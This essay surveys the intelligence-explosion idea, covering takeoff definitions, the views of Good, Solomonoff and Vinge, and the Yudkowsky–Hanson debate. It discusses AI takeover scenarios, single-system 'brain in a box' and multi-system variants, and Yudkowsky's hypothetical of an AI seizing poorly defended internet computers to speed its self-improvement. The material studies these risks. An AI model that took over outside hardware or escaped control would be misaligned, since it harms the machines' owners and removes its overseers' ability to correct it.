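# The accidental intelligence explosion and its gradual alternatives

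## What the scenario says, and the terms used to argue about it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each improved system does that work better than its predecessor, and years of progress happen in months or less. In the accidental version, nobody intends or foresees this. The scenario has roots in the 1960s, and in the 2000s and early 2010s it was a common picture of how people might lose control of advanced AI.

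In a typical version of the scenario, a laboratory starts a routine training run, the long computation in which an AI system learns from data. The resulting system is unexpectedly good at finding ways to improve AI systems, and its developers set it to work on its own code. The first improvements are modest, but they make the system better at finding more, and within days or weeks it goes from the level of a competent engineer to doing work that no human can follow. The staff understand what has happened only when it is too late to stop it. Governments find out even later and have no laws, institutions or defences ready.

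Byrnes (2025) gives a shorter version of the same story in *Foom & Doom 1*. A small team using very little compute (processing power) sets off a climb in capability that takes days to months, and the world is "utterly unprepared" for the result. "Foom" is the field's slang for that climb. There is some precedent for the surprise. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that training runs produce abilities that can surprise even the developers, and that a laboratory could cross the threshold of self-improvement without realising it. However, an unexpected ability would lead to an explosion only if it fed back on itself strongly enough.

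### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work a capable human can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the transition from roughly AGI to superintelligence.

None of these has an agreed test. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several rival definitions of AGI, including a system that can do most economically valuable work and one that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems across ten cognitive domains taken from human psychometrics. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,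 compares superintelligence with large organisations of humans rather than with individuals.

These choices affect estimates of how long takeoff will last. Someone who counts a fairly modest system as AGI dates the start of takeoff earlier, and so expects a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra makes this point in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), and suspects that this effect distorts the views of people who expect AGI within a year or two.

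Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly to include systems that rewrite their own files, systems that build separate successors, cases where humans still do almost all the work, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way, but we can conclude little from that alone.

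The strong case is an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the paper's account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper focuses on software, meaning algorithms, data and code, because a laboratory can put an improved program back to work almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

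Other definitions of an intelligence explosion use different criteria. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave their interviewees a definition in which the process eventually sustains itself without human intervention. Machine learning researchers in a 2023 survey, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, answered a question about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. If AI sped up a laboratory's research twelvefold while human staff still chose the direction, Chan and colleagues would call that an explosion, but it would not yet be one under the definition that Field and colleagues used. Percentages from different surveys are therefore not directly comparable, even when the surveys use the same term.

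### The date of AGI and the speed of takeoff

When AGI will arrive and what will happen afterward are separate questions, and people often answer one when asked the other. A forecaster in 2000 who expected AGI in 2029 and superintelligence in 2030 believed in a distant date and a very quick takeoff. Someone who expects AGI next year and superintelligence in 2060 believes in a near date and a slow takeoff.

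Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there is at least a 60% chance of AI research with no humans involved by the end of 2028. His forecast leaves open how much AI would improve over the following year, which could be a thousandfold or disappointingly little.

In a footnote to the 2026 essay, reprinted from the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect the starting point to come later.

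### Three meanings of "fast"

In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) collected about a dozen definitions after finding that people who argued for "fast" or "slow" takeoff often meant quite different things. Most of the confusion comes from people using "fast" in three senses.

One sense of a "fast" takeoff is that it takes little calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word this way in 2014, reserving it for a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days.

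Another term is "discontinuity," meaning a break from trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate one advance delivers at once. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

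The remaining sense is a growth rate that itself rises. Money at fixed interest grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time, whereas in super-exponential growth each doubling is shorter than the last. Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. Mathematically, the speed becomes infinite at that point. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to literally become infinite; some limit would stop the growth first.

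A process can be fast in one of these senses and not in the others. Suppose three technologies must each improve 1,024-fold, which takes ten doublings.

- Technology A doubles every month, as it has done for a decade. It finishes in ten months. That is quick by the calendar, yet it follows its trend exactly and its growth rate never changes.
- Technology B doubles every ten years, except that one invention multiplies it by eight overnight. The invention delivers thirty years of progress at a stroke, a clear discontinuity, but the other seven doublings still take seventy years.
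- Technology C takes forty years over its first doubling, twenty over the next, then ten, and so on. Its growth rate rises throughout, and it needs almost eighty years, the longest of the three.

Technology C is the hardest for observers to predict. In year 75 its latest doubling has taken five years, but an observer who therefore expects one more doubling in the next five years will see six.

Whether technology C broke from its trend depends on which curve the observer had drawn through the earlier points. Grace faced the same problem with the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s about five times as heavy as any ship before it. The ship was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the sizes of British warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been following a curve much like technology C's, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead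 of that curve.

A discontinuity can be predictable. The first intercontinental missiles cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace argues that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and any rocket able to fly that far had to travel very fast.

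The phrase "slow takeoff" has caused particular confusion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, popularised it for a world in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. That would still be the fastest economic change in history. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff would, on average, take less time than a sharp one, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout instead of being seriously applied to it only near the end. "Gradual" is a safer word for a takeoff in which weaker systems visibly transform the world before superintelligence arrives, though the whole process may still take only a few years.

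### Five claims in one story

The accidental scenario bundles together five claims:

- **Loop:** improvement in AI feeds on itself.
- **Speed:** the climb to superintelligence takes hours to months.
- **Surprise:** the developers did not see it coming.
- **Locality:** it happens inside one project, which leaves all others behind.
- **Unpreparedness:** society cannot respond in time.

The main alternatives to an accidental intelligence explosion are a foreseen explosion and a gradual takeoff. In the foreseen version, developers automate AI research on purpose and expect an explosion, though they may still lose control of it.

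| Claim | Accidental version | Foreseen version | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Yes | Yes | Usually, but spread across the economy |
| Speed | Yes | Yes, typically months | Not required; may take only a few years |
| Surprise | Yes | No for developers, possible for everyone else | No |
| Locality | Yes | Often, but several companies may be close together | No |
| Unpreparedness | Yes | Feared, not assumed | Left open: there are warnings, which people may ignore |

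Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for another. Byrnes, for example, defends speed, surprise and locality but doesn't think a self-improvement loop is required. He expects a new kind of algorithm, closer to the human brain than today's language models, to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work to go from looking irrelevant to reaching superintelligence. Researchers could close a gap that small without self-improving AI. If Byrnes is right, measurements of how much AI now helps with AI research are weak evidence about the danger.

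Chan and colleagues hold nearly the opposite combination of views. They take the loop and the speed seriously and worry a great deal about unpreparedness, but their account doesn't involve the developers being surprised, since the leading companies say openly that they aim to automate AI research. Chan's co-authors include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A claim that a development will be a surprise also has to specify who will be surprised, because people inside a company may know about it before the public does. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and report that 17 expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at AI research increasingly for internal use. Their detailed breakdown is less one-sided. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected such systems to stay internal, six said it would depend,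 and only four expected public release.

### Where the "brain in a box" belongs

In "Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios" (2021), Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven published stories in which AI systems with unwanted goals end up making the most important decisions about the future. The stories differ in whether AI capabilities jump suddenly (which separates the fast scenarios from the slow ones), whether one system takes over or many do, and which goals the systems pursue.

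Clarke and Martin describe the accidental explosion as the "brain in a box", the classic fast case. A single, highly autonomous system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world broadly like today's, and nobody can reverse its takeover once the explosion has happened. They give two variants of the scenario. Either the developers trained the system towards the wrong objective, or it picked up an unrelated one during training.

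In two of the other stories, speed and locality don't go together. In the "flash economy", several systems become superintelligent over a few months, slowly enough for the advance to spread between them, and they divide the world up. In "soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage", one system in an already transformed economy buys more hardware, puts more into improving itself, and pulls ahead without any jump until it can defeat all opposition.

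Unlike the brain in a box, the slow stories last for years, so they need an explanation for why people keep deploying systems that are visibly going wrong. The explanation is usually commercial competition. A weakness of the classification is that its test for "fast" combines calendar time with a break from trend, since it requires a sudden jump over a very short period, well beyond what past progress would suggest. Technology C has no obvious place in this classification because its last five doublings take less than two and a half years but stay on its own curve.

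### Measuring takeoff from the outside

Cotra's 2026 essay proposes a measure of AI's effect on technology that avoids having to define superintelligence. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced physical technology over the past 20 years or so, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all their intellectual work. The value is one if the pace has not changed and ten if the fields make a decade of progress every year.

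On the fast view, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and that AI then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but this feedback loop has to run through factories, chips and robots as well as software, so the change takes years and shows up in the physical world before science is fully automated. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI only making research modestly quicker or preventing a slowdown.

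The yardstick measures what people outside the AI companies would experience, which limits its use as an alarm. In the fast view, physical technology barely improves during the software explosion, although Cotra notes that a graph of the AI systems' own abilities would climb rapidly but smoothly throughout. Outsiders who watched only batteries and rockets would notice the change late, and it would look sudden to them.

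Cotra argues more broadly that views on takeoff, rather than on the date of AGI, now divide people who worry about AI catastrophe from people who do not. A decade ago, they disagreed about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. By early 2026, even relative sceptics often gave dates within ten years, and Cotra thinks many of them expect the world to change slowly afterwards. Interviews by Field and colleagues lend this some support. Participants largely agreed on the path from coding assistants to autonomous AI developers but disagreed about what would follow, with academics more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample was small, however. Of the 182 people invited, 25 accepted, some of whom were chosen because they had published on the subject.

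The disagreement matters a great deal in practice. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on the rest, and a year's delay would make AGI much safer. Neither would be true if AGI adds half a percentage point to economic growth.

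## 1965 to 1993: Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's surprised researchers

The idea that machines might build better machines is older than the phrase "intelligence explosion". In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann supposed that there was a critical level of complexity below which a machine can only make something simpler than itself. Above that level, in words that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) quote in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, the process "can become explosive". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) applied a similar idea to intelligence. He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

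### Good's argument

The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The argument then runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
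3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is fairly safe. If humans managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to go at least a little further. (The definition compares the machine with one person, and it takes a large community to design a computer, but copies of the machine could make up the numbers.)

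Step 4 needs more than this. Ord points out that Good leaves the repetition implicit. The second machine must design a third, the third a fourth, and so on. Each improvement must also make the next one possible at a useful rate. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor 110, the next 115 and the one after that 117.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. Or the gains might stay the same size while each redesign takes twice as long as the last. Good's definition allows both cases. The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing step an explicit premise in 2010.

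In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) accepts that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thinks this unlikely. In a footnote, he considers whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large, but he prefers other explanations for why people are not cleverer. In another footnote, he defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever happened in any science. He gives no argument for these judgements about the rate.

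In 1962 B. V. Bowden remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. His 1962 essay suggests a reason. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million went into its human form, so the hard part is building a machine that matches a small lizard. A machine that matches a baby would then cost many times more, and one that matches a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that.

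If this is right, AI would pass through the human range quickly. But evolutionary time is a poor guide to engineering difficulty, and the same essay contains a counterexample. Computers in 1962 could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, but nobody had built anything with a lizard's general abilities.

### An invention that people wanted

In Good's account, people build the ultraintelligent machine on purpose. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and it treats the project as an investment. One estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though "the sign is uncertain". Simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion. Funders would probably offer no more than a thousandth of a Keynes,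 but Good expected them to become more generous after seeing what people and computers working closely together could do by about 1980. The backers would therefore know what they were paying for and would already have seen impressive weaker systems.

Good also did not assume that one project would leave the others behind. In the 1962 essay, he imagined the first two machines, one American and one Russian, meeting by satellite link and deciding to merge. He thought there should eventually be only one machine, under United Nations control.

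In the 1965 argument, the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because the machine's advice on how to control it is useful only if the machine is already cooperative. Good's own concluding section repeats the line about the last invention without the condition, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes the famous passage but stops just before the condition. The 1959 report had stated more bluntly that the outcome could be utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

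Good's dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the earlier essay, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff supplied the rate of improvement that Good had left out. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that if artificial computer scientists ever matched human ones in number and ability, research would go twice as fast and the next halving would take two years.

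In Ord's retelling, the first doubling takes two years, so the limit is reached after four. Solomonoff's own figure for the first doubling is four years. If research speed doubles whenever computing power does, the doublings take 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … years, and the limit is eight years. The first three doublings take seven years, and the first ten take about three days less than eight years.

Solomonoff's actual calculation also includes the money. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

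- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. The constant *A* is about 0.173, which gives a doubling every four years when humans work alone.

For any positive spending, *c* becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the infinity point. *R* is 1 when one year's budget at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the infinity point is then about four and a half years away. With a tenth of the money it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

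Solomonoff also guessed that ten thousand computers with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in about 11 more years, around 2036. He expected the scientific community to grow, in effect, at least a hundredfold, though not literally to infinity.

The result depends on the second equation, which assumes that the fiftieth doubling takes no more research than the first. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the one before, faster researchers would only just keep up, so every doubling would take four years and ten would take forty. If each needed one and a half times as much, the series would be 4 + 3 + 2¼ + …, which still has a limit, but at 16 years. The results of the mathematical models of the 2020s also depend on how much more research each doubling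 needs than the last.

Solomonoff recognised the continued fall in computing costs as the weak point and called it the critical part of the equations. That fall had depended on a run of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For those still undiscovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Ord adds that keeping the trend going has taken growing amounts of labour and capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

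A limit of that second kind rules out the infinity but does little to show that growth would be slow. Suppose that no doubling can take less than six months. The series becomes 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ and so on, which has no finite sum, so growth never becomes infinite. But ten doublings still take only ten and a half years, compared with about eight in the original series.

There was very little evidence for the self-improvement loop itself in 1985. Solomonoff reported two attempts at self-improving programs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

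Solomonoff's paper is more concrete than Good's about unpreparedness. A research community a hundred times larger might produce a century of science in a year. Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all arriving within twelve months, and added that people had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped the machines could explain the new technologies and predict the effects of social policies. Nobody in the paper is taken by surprise, though, because people spend a decade buying machines between the first one with human ability and the point where the machines match the whole field.

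### Vinge adds the surprise

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the idea that an intelligence explosion could happen by accident. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The singularity is the point at which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Sandberg counts nine meanings of the word in later use and distinguishes this one, a prediction horizon, from Good's explosion, which is a claim about growth.

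Vinge wrote that the event that sets off the change will likely be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that "We were just tweaking some parameters". In his scenario, the human era is over a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two.

Just before predicting that the researchers might be surprised, Vinge wrote that a runaway of intellect will probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. That is a reason to expect rapid progress once the process has begun, but it doesn't show that the start would be a surprise, because people can start a fast process deliberately, knowing what will happen. The start would surprise the people running the experiment only if systems just short of the threshold looked useless. Vinge assumed this by using the word "catatonic", but gave no reason to believe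 it.

Another part of the essay gives a little support to the idea that researchers would be surprised. Vinge expected the software for a thinking machine to involve many false starts, and so to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The first program to work would then have computing power to spare. Vinge didn't connect this with the surprised researchers, and it too is mainly a reason to expect intelligence to rise quickly. A long period of trial and error could just as easily produce many half-working programs that would alert researchers to what was coming.

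Vinge did expect other kinds of warning, as automation reached higher-level jobs and the idea of a singularity became commonplace. He thought the event "may still be a great surprise" when it happened, just as people who live near a fault line expect an earthquake without knowing the day. But expecting an explosion makes it less of a surprise. Researchers who know that one is possible can test each new system for signs of it, which Vinge's imagined team had apparently not done while adjusting its parameters.

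In a September talk for Accelerating Change 2005, Vinge (2005) described a "hard takeoff" that might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He listed "some random, innocent experiment", a marketing coup and an arms race as possible causes. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he instead described deliberate research, in which a group explores the parameters of a general theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world in hours.

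This time he gave two reasons. Malicious code such as the Slammer worm had spread extremely fast, and early humans had changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Neither is strong support. The worm is evidence that a finished program can copy itself quickly, not that a program can quickly become more capable. The rise of humans is better evidence that a new kind of mind can speed up change enormously, but it took many thousands of years and did not result from an experiment.

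Sandberg describes another way progress could surprise people, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that requires no jump in ability. Machine intelligence rises at a steady rate, but people barely notice differences below the human level, so the ability they perceive grows exponentially. If perceived ability multiplies by about 2.7 with each unit of real progress, a machine ten units short of human level seems about 22,000 times less capable than a person. Its ability then appears to rise suddenly. This could well explain the public's surprise, but it explains researchers' surprise less well, because they can measure the steady progress directly if they have a good test.

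In comments from 2003, included in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, Vinge also gave what he considered the strongest argument against his own forecast, which was that software engineers might never learn to organise the hardware into a mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so software becomes only twice as effective when the improvement in hardware goes from a thousandfold to a millionfold. He also wrote that a hard takeoff, which he now described as lasting a few hundred hours, would be very difficult to plan for, and that a soft takeoff lasting decades or more would be much easier. Neither category covers an explosion lasting a year or two.

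### Which of the five claims each author made

The loop is the only claim that Good, Solomonoff and Vinge all clearly made. Only Solomonoff calculated how long the explosion would take, and his answer was about a decade, far longer than the hours or months of the accidental version. Only Vinge wrote of the developers being surprised. None of the three argued that the explosion would be local. Vinge's anecdote suggests a single team, but in the next sentence he says that networked computers everywhere might seem to wake at once.

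| Claim | Good | Solomonoff | Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Yes, with no rate | Yes, with equations | Yes |
| Speed | Faster than any earlier science | About 11 years on his main estimate | Possibly days to months |
| Surprise | No | No | Likely, perhaps even for the researchers |
| Locality | No | No | Suggested at most |
| Unpreparedness | Left open; machines might solve the problems they cause | Yes, though machines might help | Yes; "beyond any hope of control" |

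## 2001 to 2011: Yudkowsky, Hanson and the first full debate

Unlike Good, Solomonoff and Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an intelligence explosion would happen in one place. He expected a single AI system to improve itself, within weeks or hours, until it was far ahead of everything else in the world. The economist Robin Hanson also thought growth might speed up enormously, but expected the whole economy to speed up together. In late 2008 they argued about this for weeks on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared.

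### Seed AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for the kind of system he had in mind. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rewrites. (This stretches the term AGI, since such a program could hardly do a capable human's work on its first day.)

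A seed AI needs only to improve its own program well enough to get started, whereas Good's argument started from a machine that already surpassed every human at everything. A small team might therefore set off an explosion without first building anything impressive. This is much closer to Vinge's scenario, in which the researchers are surprised, than to Good's, in which a costly machine has well-informed backers. Yudkowsky wanted people to plan for this possibility. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) discussed seed AI as part of a design for a benevolent, or "Friendly", system.

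In a mailing-list message on seed AI milestones, Yudkowsky distinguished weak self-improvement, which is ordinary learning, from strong self-improvement, in which a system consciously changes its own thinking or source code. In the weak cases he considered, the improvement came from a powerful outside process that did not get stronger. He concluded that these cases are a poor guide to a system that drives its own development, and that such a system might grow slower than exponentially at first and faster than exponentially later.

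### A loop with no outside designer

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from 2008. In them, Yudkowsky sorts the causes of any human achievement, such as a bridge, into five levels:

1. Natural selection built the human brain.
2. The brain's circuitry does the thinking.
3. Science and mathematics tell people how to find things out.
4. Physics tells them how gravity works and how much weight steel can bear.
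5. Engineers use all of this to design the bridge.

Progress at the lower levels has hardly ever changed the top two. People invented writing and science, but nobody has rewired the human brain, so the brains doing the work have stayed much the same throughout history. Suppose someone asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming task, like the bridge. But if the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one and think better from then on. Yudkowsky called this recursion, and he thought it had no real precedent.

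He also described ways progress could be uneven without recursion. In a cascade, one discovery opens the way to others of a different kind. Farming led to regular trade, then debts, then records of debts, and then writing. A cycle repeats the same gain, as when an investor reinvests bond interest in more bonds. An insight makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Insights can cascade, but they don't cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky's list ended with "magic", meaning that a smarter mind would find shortcuts its makers could not imagine. That may well be true, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

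### Fizzle or explosion

Yudkowsky expected a recursive system either to stall or to explode, with very little in between. One of his examples of stalling was an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) working on its own code. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed from each gain lets it find another gain a fifth as large, the total goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never exceeds 25%.

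Let *k* be the ratio of each gain to the one before it, which is 0.2 for the compiler. If *k* is below 1, the gains shrink and their total has a limit. If *k* is above 1, the gains grow and their total has no limit. The gains stay the same size only if *k* is exactly 1. Yudkowsky wrote that gradual improvement would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns to get through an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

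This depends on *k* staying the same. If the easy improvements come first, *k* could start above 1 and later fall below it, and the system would improve quickly for a while and then level off. Yudkowsky's other way of putting the argument also leaves more room than he allowed. When people of fixed ability improve a technology, its level *y* depends on time, so *y* = *f*(*t*). When the technology improves itself, its rate of growth depends on its level, so d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*). Suppose that the rate is some power of the level, d*y*/d*t* = *y*ᵃ, starting from *y* = 1:

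- If *a* = 2, *y* becomes infinite at *t* = 1.
- If *a* = 1, *y* grows exponentially, like reinvested interest.
- If *a* = ½, *y* = (1 + *t*/2)², so it is 4 times its starting level at *t* = 2 and 36 times at *t* = 10.

The system neither stalls nor explodes when *a* = ½, or at any other value of *a* between 0 and 1, so gradual growth occurs across a wide range of values, not a narrow one. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued over this middle ground again in 2021.

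Yudkowsky argued that returns would not diminish like this, at least up to the human level. Natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains, and progress had not slowed. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times as large. Yudkowsky reasoned that if natural selection, a blind search, had not run into diminishing returns, an intelligent search should not either.

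This is decent evidence that no steep barrier lies just below human intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what lies above, or about how quickly engineers use up good ideas, because engineers, unlike evolution, can take the obvious improvements first. Yudkowsky acknowledged as a loophole that engineers might run out of good ideas quickly, but thought it unlikely. He also doubted that anyone could solve equations like these to predict a real AI's course, and made only qualitative predictions.

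A system could also cross the threshold by suddenly gaining more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to make its planned changes. He then imagined it taking over poorly defended computers on the internet, or renting more. If ten thousand times the computing power made it improve ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five. Any further improvement would also run on the new machines, so it would be more likely to lead to others.

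In the debate, Yudkowsky thought three paths were possible, one of which was the accidental intelligence explosion. On this path, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is less clever than they are but much faster. It passes *k* = 1, reaches the level of a very smart human, works out the theory of its own intelligence, and then rapidly becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky called this the major nightmare scenario for an unfriendly AI. On the second path, programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence deliberately build a safe self-improving system. On the third, which he thought less likely, researchers rather than the AI drive the improvement, and the system rises fairly smoothly to the level of an average human.

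### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's best-known analogy for the threshold is the first nuclear reactor, which he described in the debate and in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In 1942 physicists stacked layers of graphite and uranium into a pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of further splittings that one splitting causes is also called *k*. Enrico Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

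On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, Fermi had the last control rod drawn out a little at a time. After each early step, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3.25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the reading would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000-fold.

The pile was running at *k* = 1.0006, so each generation of neutrons was 0.06% larger than the last, and their number doubled in about 1,155 generations. (Yudkowsky rounds this to 1,200.) A generation took about a tenth of a second, so doubling took just under two minutes. At *k* = 0.9994, one starting neutron would have led to about 1,667 in total, including itself, before the reaction died out.

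Generations lasted that long only because a few neutrons were delayed. For every 100 atoms that split, about 242 neutrons come out almost at once and another 1.58 about ten seconds later. These delayed neutrons are less than 1% of the total, but they lengthen the average generation enough for people to control the reaction. Without them, a generation would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, and at the same *k* the output would double roughly every tenth of a second.

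The analogy supports the claim that there could be a threshold. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, and a tiny change in *k* determined whether the reaction died out or grew. Yudkowsky also used it to warn against judging the speed of a future AI by the speed of AI research. The pile took years to build, but once it was running, the speed of the reaction depended on the neutrons and not on how fast the physicists worked.

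However, it doesn't show that self-improvement past the threshold would be fast, because the speed also depends on the generation time, which here is the length of one round of self-improvement. With *k* = 1.0006, the doubling time would be 22 years if a round took a week and 48 days if it took an hour. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers run much faster than human thought, which is a reason to expect short rounds, but a round that included a long training run or a set of experiments would take as long as those took.

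If anything, the story is evidence against surprise, because Fermi foresaw the chain reaction and kept it well under control. He calculated the critical layer in advance, predicted where the reading would level off and knew which step would be the last. That morning an automatic safety rod had even dropped into the pile and shut it down before it reached the threshold. Yudkowsky pointed out Fermi's foresight himself, remarking that 1942 would have been a bad year to study at the University of Chicago if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

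Two arguments still favour surprise. The first is that a leading expert can be badly wrong nine years ahead, as Ernest Rutherford was in 1933 when he said that anyone hoping for power from the atom was talking "moonshine". That supports surprise among outsiders and over the long run, but not among the people building the machine. The second and better argument is that AI has no equivalent of Fermi's theory. Nobody can calculate *k* for a program in advance, because each improvement has to be a new one, whereas every neutron does the same thing. That difference is real, but it means the case for surprise rests on the state of AI theory rather than on the comparison with the pile.

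Yudkowsky gave three reasons in the chapter for assuming that large jumps are possible: the assumption is the cautious one, it discourages people from building AI they don't understand, and he thought such jumps were probable. Only the third is a reason to believe that the jumps will happen.

### EURISKO

The debate had one real example of a program that rewrote its own methods, EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to design computer chips and fleets for the space-war game Traveller. It became champion at Traveller without having played a human before.

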